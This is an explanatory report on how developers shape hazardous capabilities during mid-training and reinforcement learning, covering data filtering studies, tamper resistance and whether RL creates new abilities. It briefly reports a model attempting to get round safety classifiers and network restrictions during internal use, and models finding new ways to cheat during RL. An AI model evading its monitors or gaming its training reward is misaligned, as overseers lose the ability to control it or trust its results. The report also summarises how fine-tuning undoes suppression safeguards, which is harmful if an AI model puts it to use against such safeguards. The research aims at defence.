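# Shaping hazardous AI capability during mid-training and reinforcement learning

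## The stages of training and the kinds of hazardous capability

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, gives the model its command of language and most of its facts. Shorter stages then teach it to reason through problems, operate software and work on a task for hours. During training, a model can acquire hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as exploiting software flaws or making a biological weapon.

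Several developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of hazardous capability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. If a model crosses a threshold in its last weeks of training, a safeguard that takes months to build may not be ready in time. Developers can also intervene during those weeks. This section therefore asks which safeguards work in the stages after pretraining, and whether intervening then reduces the lead time, which is how far ahead of a measurable threshold crossing work on a safeguard must begin.

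### One model from start to release

Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developer, Reflection, published an unusually full account of the stages of Beam's training in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

**Pretraining.** Reflection trained the model to predict the next token on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 40 per cent came from web pages, 35 per cent from program code and 24 per cent from material in science, engineering and mathematics. Reflection filtered out harmful content before this stage, which is the only time a developer can do so. Once the run ends, the developer can't simply remove a document from the weights, and has to train again or try to suppress what the model learned.

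**Mid-training** keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Beam's mid-training began with specialised science, competitive programming, software engineering and command-line use, then moved to long documents until the model could take in a million tokens at once. Mistakes are easier to fix at this stage than in pretraining. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training, so redoing mid-training from the last pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) would take about an eighth as many tokens as redoing pretraining.

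In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model learns to imitate worked examples. For Beam, this stage was short and taught the chat format, the syntax for calling tools and some habits of reasoning. An earlier version of the model produced the examples, and Reflection filtered them for correctness. The order of the stages can vary. For example, the K2 Team did most of the fine-tuning of its largest model after reinforcement learning, to patch the remaining gaps.

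**Reinforcement learning (RL)** trains a model on a set of tasks, each with a scoring rule. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Reflection started with several million tasks, kept nearly one million, and had the model make over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A developer can still change the training during a run. Reflection changed the mixture of tasks five times, added harder software tasks when the run was 83 per cent complete, and kept updating its rules against cheating as the model found new ways to cheat.

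Reflection also used a separate training run to produce an "alignment expert", a version of the model that learned when to refuse. It then merged this version with the expert that had learned to do the tasks.

**Testing, internal use and release.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests on several snapshots of the model during training. The company bases its final judgement on the release candidate and on the trend leading up to it. Staff were already using the model on real systems before its public release, and monitoring of that use caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs.

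Training can continue after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes post-deployment updates, often made by continual fine-tuning, among the stages of development. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can also add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Reflection can't do any of that to a copy of Beam that someone has already downloaded.

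### Knowledge, skill and willingness

The claim that a model can help make a weapon covers three separate things: knowledge (facts and protocols), skill (carrying out long tasks reliably) and willingness (complying when someone asks). These mostly come from different stages of training, and a safeguard that works on one may have no effect on the others.

Much of the knowledge needed for cyber offence is in ordinary code and documentation, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant for programmers. Skill seems scarcer than knowledge. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had improved at identifying software vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them. The two activities draw on overlapping knowledge, but exploitation also requires a chain of steps that must all work, which looks much more like what RL trains.

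Nor does the training need to be about hacking. Anthropic says that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". This is the developer's own account, and a hedged one. It's plausible, though, because skills do spread in training. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch of RL in which, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, there were no search or browsing tasks at all. (That is a harmless skill, and one model. Whether attack skills spread in the same way needs its own evidence.)

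Knowledge contributes more to the hazard in biology than in cyber offence, which is why data filtering (removing text on a hazardous subject from the training data) has attracted most interest in biology. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. These people can do the physical work and supply a laboratory bench, but they lack the facts, the protocols and someone to tell them what went wrong.

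But the higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team. Skill matters again here, because the model would need to design something new and solve the problems that come up along the way, which takes more than looking up protocols. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it can't confidently rule them out, and judges that the model does not reach CB-2.

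Willingness is the easiest of the three to observe from outside and to mistake for safety. On Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Those figures don't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. To measure this for its own models, Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. In its test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only Opus 5 fell well short of running an operation by itself, and the finished model refused the tasks. Anthropic defines its capability thresholds by what a model can do, so only the helpful-only result is relevant to them.

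Developers also don't use the same standard to rate hazardous capability. Reflection rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The rating means Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could earn this rating even if the comparable models were already dangerous.

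### How much capability comes late?

The worry about lead time assumes that capability increasingly comes from the later stages of training. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, improvements have increasingly come from post-training (their term for fine-tuning and RL) and from extra computing power at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs still help. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, went further in January 2026, claiming that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL alone. That claim did not come from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis also wrote that OpenAI had since fixed its problems with pretraining, so even if the claim is right, it may describe a period that has ended.

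A training stage can contribute far more capability than its share of computing power, or "compute", suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that most language models had until recently received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than afterwards. Reasoning methods changed this from around September 2024. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Post-training would still cost only a tenth as much as pretraining, but it would replace $180 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

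Beam used far more RL compute relative to pretraining. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs (the chips that do the training) for just under four weeks of pretraining, and about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks of RL. Measured in GPU time, RL was roughly 1.7 times pretraining. This overstates RL's share of the computation, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating attempts. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak capacity, and Reflection measured 21 per cent for Beam's pretraining. On these figures, Beam's RL took between 0.4 and 1.6 times the compute of its pretraining, far more than one hundredth.

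*K2-Horizon*, by contrast, says that pretraining accounts for most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. Excluding RL, mid-training and fine-tuning together made up about 13 per cent of the tokens for the K2 Team's largest model. The RL took 4.7 days, though that figure counts only the longest path, since the team trained several specialist versions in parallel.

RL's share of GPU-hours varies too widely among smaller projects to give a typical figure. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours of RL out of about 53,000, or 1.4 per cent. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) records 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined. Both teams adapted existing models, so these figures exclude the original pretraining.

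Developers might converge on a best share of the training budget for RL if there is one, but two papers differ on how that share changes as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a small budget is better spent on extra pretraining and that RL should get a growing proportion as the budget grows. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), RL's best share also grows at first but later falls, and pretraining keeps the largest share when all the stages draw on one budget. The first result comes from experiments that include models as small as 20 million parameters, and the second mainly from theory. I wouldn't use either to predict what a company will do with a model thousands of times larger.

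Comparing stages by token count understates RL's share of compute, because each token takes more operations in RL than in mid-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the standard estimate that mid-training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes 6 × P × T operations. In RL, besides the update, the model must generate each token (2P operations), and a reference copy may have to process it (another 2P). Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, asks researchers to report total operations and how they divide them between model size, attempts, updates and scoring.

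The names of the stages are partly convention. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens of general text, then 1 trillion that passed a stricter quality filter, then 0.9 trillion that lengthen the context and add reasoning and agent data. The Solar team counts all of this as pretraining, though Reflection would probably call the last part mid-training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) blurs the stages further by mixing mid-training data into the RL updates. A rule that applied only "after pretraining" would therefore cover different work at different companies.

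The premise still holds best for skill. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Beam solved 35 per cent of tasks at the first attempt when its RL run was 79 per cent complete, and 41 per cent at the end. A test at the earlier point would have missed that gain, and Reflection saw no sign of a plateau as it added compute. The premise is much weaker for knowledge, most of which still comes from pretraining. Whether RL creates abilities or strengthens ones the base model already had is a separate dispute, which can't be settled by comparing shares of compute.

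Outsiders can't calculate how much compute went into each stage of training for the leading closed models. In its description of how it trained Opus 5, Anthropic names the broad sources of data and says that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining, but it doesn't give the parameter count, token count, compute or division between stages. The model's knowledge runs to May 2026 and Anthropic published the system card on 24 July, so at least some of the training used material less than three months old at release.

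## Mid-training and the filtering of its data

Mid-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, yet it can have a disproportionately large effect on what a model is good at. Developers use it to improve mathematics and coding, and the same method could work for a hazardous subject. Experiments on biology and medicine show that data filtering can keep much of a subject out of a model with few drawbacks. They also suggest that a filter loses much of its effect if it starts late, so filtering only the data a model sees late in training may do much less to make it safer.

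### Why a small dataset can have a large effect

During mid-training, a developer gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the model's weights. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which documents a model trained on, describes this as an annealing stage.

Part of the effect comes from concentration, since a collection of text can take up a much larger share of mid-training than it would of pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models, so outsiders can inspect the mid-training mixture. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), mid-training used 100 billion tokens drawn from a much larger pool. One collection of synthetic mathematics text was included in full and made up 10.7 per cent of the mixture. In a pretraining run of 5 trillion tokens, the same text would have made up about 0.2 per cent. The collection was also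 used for the previous model, OLMo 2, where it supplied about a fifth of the smallest version of the mixture and was repeated two or four times in the larger versions.

The Olmo team also searched for the data that worked best. It ran many small tests of single datasets, looking for gains in particular abilities, and then tested whole mixtures, including after supervised fine-tuning. This kind of search is not specific to harmless abilities, so a team that measured progress with a test of hazardous knowledge would find the data that raised scores on that test.

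The learning rate also affects how much the model retains from each batch. While the rate is high, each batch changes the weights a lot, and later batches can partly undo those changes. As the rate falls, less is overwritten, so the model retains much of what it learned last. Many developers also raise the rate again before lowering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) lowered the rate to one twenty-fifth of its peak during pretraining, returned it to the peak for mid-training, and then lowered it to zero. The first mid-training batches could therefore move the weights about 25 times as far as the last pretraining batches.

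The peak learning rate seems to matter less than one might expect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares models with different peak rates after 300 billion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training. Doubling the peak changed the average score on a set of standard tests only from 64.6 to 64.2. Two models with nearly seven times as much pretraining and a high-quality mid-training mixture scored 73.8 and 73.9. Some of that nine-point rise may come from the extra pretraining rather than the better mixture.

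*KletterMix* (2026), a project on German training data, is a cleaner experiment because its five mid-training runs all start from the same published Olmo 3 checkpoint and differ only in how much of the text comes from the project's own dataset. Each run uses 12 billion tokens, about an eighth of what the Olmo team used, so when a developer publishes a pretraining checkpoint, other people can choose the mid-training data using fairly little compute.

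Mid-training also prepares a model for RL, which can reinforce successful attempts only if the model sometimes makes them. The Olmo 3 mixture therefore includes worked reasoning and examples of following instructions, which resemble data from later training stages more than web pages. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes a recipe for making Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, better suited to RL. The researchers first hold the learning rate steady while the model improves at mathematics. They then split training into several branches, each with different data and a falling learning rate. According to *OctoThinker*, the falling rate amplifies the effect of the new data, and the branches take little compute because they are short.

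If mid-training can prepare a model for RL in mathematics, it may do the same for an attack skill, and a test at the end of mid-training might not show it. (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* studies how the stages combine, under controlled conditions and on harmless tasks.)

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, asked whether keeping text about a hazardous subject out of a model's training data would prevent the model from learning about it. As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to the subject of biological weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers call the knowledge these questions measure "biothreat proxy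 knowledge". The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics.

The filter first searched every training document for terms on a blocklist. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 91 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.

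A document with two or more blocked terms goes to a classifier, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Most of these were scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to letting hazardous ones through.

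A developer can also skip the classifier and reject every document with two or more blocked terms. This blocklist-only version removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the mid-training documents. The two-step version, with the classifier, removed about 5 per cent of the mid-training documents. The researchers replaced those removed documents with ones that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw plenty of science.

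Building the two-step filter and running it on all the data took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one model. About two thirds of that was used to prepare examples for the classifier, and a developer could reuse those examples for its next model. Running the classifier over only the mid-training data took about 0.02 per cent.

To measure the filter's effect, the researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens of a mixture. Half of the mixture was new web text, about 30 per cent was academic and reference material, and the rest was mostly instruction-following examples. The researchers used more science than OLMo 2's developers had, because the unfiltered model needed to learn enough of the proxy subject for filtering to make a measurable difference.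 All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on filtered data repeated some documents.

### What the models failed to learn

Language models can sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. Three other models did this for 405 of the WMDP-Bio questions, so O'Brien and colleagues left those out and used the remaining 868. They also ran a harder version of the test, with 1,076 questions, that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model rates as most likely. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

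The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the multiple-choice test and 36 per cent on a harder version with the options hidden. The researchers' preferred combination, which used the blocklist alone in pretraining and the two-step filter in mid-training, lowered the scores to 34 and 27 per cent. It removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge on the harder version, but only about half of the margin above chance on the multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining margin reflects skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

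General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the model trained with the preferred combination scored 44.8 per cent and the unfiltered model 44.9 per cent. The average over four general tests rose by nearly two points, but almost all of the rise came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

This is good evidence that the filter doesn't damage a small model, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't damage a leading one. A model that scores 45 per cent on MMLU, where guessing earns 25, has little advanced knowledge to lose, so a loss that would matter to a working biologist might not show up. The models also hadn't undergone supervised fine-tuning or RL.

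### Resistance to further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject that its developer left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the subject but stayed below the unfiltered model's starting level. The researchers also tested models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's processing of a subject. Those models returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

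The difference makes sense if circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and only keeps the model from using it. A little training of almost any kind can undo that, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

In its blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI claims tamper resistance rather than "tamper-robustness" because it doesn't expect a filter to hold against an unlimited amount of good data. Each run of the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can train for 100 steps can usually train for thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to get than computing power, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure covers three subjects and includes writing the test questions, so it's only a rough guide to what an attacker would have to spend. The filter is probably most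 effective against people who have neither the data nor the expertise to collect it.

### Filtering one stage and not the other

The researchers tried each version of the filter in each stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. On the two proxy tests, a lower score means a more effective filter.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Proxy test, multiple choice | Proxy test, options hidden | MMLU |
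|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist only | Two-step | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Two-step | Blocklist only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

Every combination did much better than no filter, and the differences between the combinations were small. Making the mid-training filter stricter lowered the score with the answer options hidden but slightly raised the multiple-choice score, whichever filter the researchers had used in pretraining. An accuracy of 35 per cent on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could explain much of these differences. The stricter mid-training filter more consistently lowered the MMLU score, by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

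None of the 18 released models and checkpoints that O'Brien and colleagues list combines unfiltered pretraining with filtered mid-training, so they don't show the effect of filtering only mid-training. None combines filtered pretraining with unfiltered mid-training either. Both experiments would take fairly little compute, because the release includes checkpoints from the end of pretraining, with and without filtering. Another team would only have to do the mid-training, which used a tenth as many tokens as pretraining.

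The blocklist caught about 34 million documents in the pretraining data and 8 million in the mid-training data. Filtering only the mid-training data would therefore have left four fifths of them in the training data, which suggests why a late filter might disappoint. The count probably understates the late filter's value, since the documents a model trains on last may affect it more, but we can't tell from the count how much more.

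Mid-training also lets a developer add text as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in false information about the proxy subject, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than leaving the subject out. They had a language model write two false versions of the WMDP-Bio papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess the answers. The researchers also suspect that the errors weren't consistent across papers, because the language model rewrote each paper separately.

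### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested when filtering has to start. Their method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Medical text is spread across so many documents that filtering whole documents is imprecise. The researchers' classifier found medical tokens in all but about 23 per cent of the documents in their web data. Their document-level filter flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes much non-medical text and still lets through medical sentences in documents about other subjects.

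The token filter uses a classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or computer security. The researchers tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still sees them as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but replaces each medical token with a blank marker so the model never sees it.

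Removal worked best. For the largest model, Rathi and Radford report that it imposed a 7,000-fold compute penalty on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for the document filter. They measured how well the filtered model predicts medical text and estimated that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to do equally well. The penalty also grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

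The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their open-ended answers were often fluent but nonsensical, and one model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Performance fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in the other subjects.

Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, by training the models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. The largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had undergone unlearning, a method applied late to suppress knowledge that a model already has. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. These margins are useful but far smaller than the 7,000-fold figure, because an attacker can use concentrated medical text and start from a model that already has the rest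 of its knowledge.

In an appendix to the paper, Rathi and Radford varied when the filter began, using loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting it 40 per cent of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective, measured by the compute penalty. They conclude that filtering only towards the end is "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

This is the most direct evidence against relying on a mid-training filter, since mid-training usually starts much later than the 40 per cent mark. The case isn't quite the same, though, because the models trained on one kind of web text throughout, with no special mixture in the last stage. If a mid-training mixture is unusually rich in a hazardous subject, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* was, filtering it should achieve more than the appendix suggests. Even then, the filter can only prevent further learning.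 A mid-training filter is easiest to justify as the continuation of a pretraining filter, because a developer that keeps a subject out of pretraining could otherwise teach it to the model by accident in the last tenth of the tokens.

### Restoring the withheld data for vetted users

Some people, such as vaccine researchers, have good reasons to want the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable version to users it trusts. The developer would train one filtered model, make a copy, and train the copy on the withheld data. Early filtering would make the public version safer, and late training, normally used to add safeguards, would instead add the hazardous capability for a small group.

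Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, but parts of it look practical. The medical fine-tuning experiment shows that a filtered model can catch up with an unfiltered one, at least in predicting text on the subject. A developer has far more material than the attacker in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. If the documents that the blocklist caught in pretraining were of average length, they came to about 42 billion tokens, 140 times what that attacker used. For mathematics, *OctoThinker* describes splitting one training run into branches with different data.

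Rathi and Radford argue that restoring the data would be reasonably cheap for the developer because filtering has most of its effect early in training. Their timing experiment supports this only indirectly, because it gave models medical text early and withheld it later, whereas a vetted version would get the text last. The cost also depends on when the developer makes the copy. If it does so before RL, it would have to run RL on both versions, and for a model like Beam the second run might cost as much as pretraining again. If it does so after RL, it would pay for RL only once, but the new training might weaken the skills that RL had taught.

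The plan also relies on keeping the second model's weights secret. Anyone who stole them would have the withheld knowledge immediately, whereas someone who stole the public version would still have to find the withheld data and train on it. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive knowledge in a database instead of making a second model. The filtered model could search the database only when working for a trusted user. The database should be easier to update and to withdraw. It would suit questions that a document can answer, but might be less useful for specialist work that requires understanding the whole subject.

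### Errors, side effects and limits

Every filter makes mistakes. In one of the *Deep Ignorance* tests, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents on the proxy subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which a medical researcher would use every day. The missed documents are the more serious problem. In the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe filtering as promising but warn that datasets are too large for a developer to be sure of finding everything. The *Deep Ignorance* pretraining text was in English, and a filter for a multilingual model would have to recognise the subject in every language the model is trained on.

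Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's output to measure the effect of such mistakes, and found that even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, but this removes more harmless text, and making up for that loss requires a larger model or more training. Rathi and Radford also warn that the favourable trend with size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter missed. The largest model in either study had 6.9 billion parameters, so neither study rules this out.

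The loss of useful knowledge is harder to judge. A narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a capable model to work out much of what is missing, while a broad one may remove knowledge that legitimate scientists want. The small models could lose the proxy subject while keeping most of their general biology, so the two are at least partly separable at that level. This may not hold at a specialist's level, because knowledge of how a pathogen spreads is useful for both vaccines and weapons.

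The conflict is clearer for cyber offence, where much of the knowledge is in the ordinary code that a model for programmers needs. The classifiers in these experiments also recognise text by its subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that text can strengthen an ability without mentioning it, and their filter would let that text through.

Another long-standing worry is that a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it. Experiments on offensive language support this to some extent, as models trained on less of it were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the kind of behaviour matters, because a model can produce abusive text without specialised facts, whereas help with a weapon depends on precise facts from a small part of the training data.

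Rathi and Radford tested this worry by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model seems to have learned to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is enough for refusing all medical questions. In a separate test, small token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so developers might have more trouble training a model to refuse only some medical questions.

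A filter also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the proxy subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This limitation matters more for models that can search the web than for the small models in the experiment, and it's one reason the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

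## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or strengthens existing ones

RL makes models better at the tasks they train on, but researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities. It might teach a model to solve problems that its base model (the model before RL and other post-training) could never solve, or it might only make the model reliable at problems the base model already solved occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, a developer could estimate what the finished model will be able to do by giving the base model enough attempts at each test. RL also wouldn't teach the model a subject that the developer had kept out of earlier training. If RL creates abilities, the developer can't safely assume that tests of the base model will reveal what the finished model can do, or that the model will remain ignorant of the excluded subject.

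### How a model learns from checked answers

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. During training, the model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and the program gives each attempt 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. An update then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones, and the process repeats with new problems.

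GRPO, a common algorithm, gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.6, so a rare success has a larger effect.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Training doesn't push the model away from its wrong answers either, because they all received the same reward. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that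 no algorithm in this family can make progress if the model never produces a correct answer.

After training on easier problems, the model may begin to solve a problem like this occasionally. Much of the dispute is about how far such training can extend the model's abilities.

### Measuring ability with repeated attempts

If a model's accuracy rises from 30 to 60 per cent, it may have learned to solve new problems or become more consistent at those it could already sometimes solve. To distinguish these, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

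If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72 per cent. If RL raised pass@1 to 50 per cent, that would be a 50-fold increase, but pass@128 would rise only to nearly 100 per cent. If the chance of success in one attempt were zero, pass@k would be zero for any k. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore suggests greater reliability, while a rise at large k suggests that the model can solve something new.

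In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts from the sample that contain at least one success. They average this share over many problems.

Results at large k need care because a lucky guess counts as a success, and more attempts make one more likely. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. These experiments can therefore show only that an ability is new relative to some number of attempts.

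### Evidence that RL only sharpens the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

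The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. After 450 training steps, pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On 821 similar problems held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. The model became far more reliable but solved a slightly narrower range of problems, probably because RL makes rewarded approaches more likely and other approaches rarer, including some that would have solved other problems.

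One base model solved 23 of the 30 questions in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Coding results were similar, except that an RL-trained model solved one problem that its base model had missed. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When researchers read one base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it had solved less than 5 per cent of the time, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

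The paper by Yue and colleagues was runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its conclusion applies to current RL methods, and they suggest that better exploration or many rounds of interaction with an environment might change it. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. That makes sense, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one would rarely have written.

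One objection is that the RL runs were too short. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA published ProRL, a recipe for much longer runs with several techniques to keep the model trying varied approaches, and claimed that it expanded what a model could do. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared its models with their starting point question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, using thousands of attempts on many of the questions.

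Their results mostly favour the sharpening view. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly in one attempt and the starting model 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100 per cent. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Some of these changes must be noise, because a question that a model solves on average once in n attempts will be solved at least once in only about 63 per cent of samples of n attempts, so two samples from the same model would also differ. But noise doesn't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

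But the model did gain some abilities. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL version kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. Most of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics, in areas where the starting model had probably had less practice.

### Evidence that RL adds abilities

A net loss in pass@k at large k can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks only the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during RL, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The base model may have failed some of the newly solved problems by chance, for the reason given above. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which restricting the updates to the hardest group of problems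 raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.
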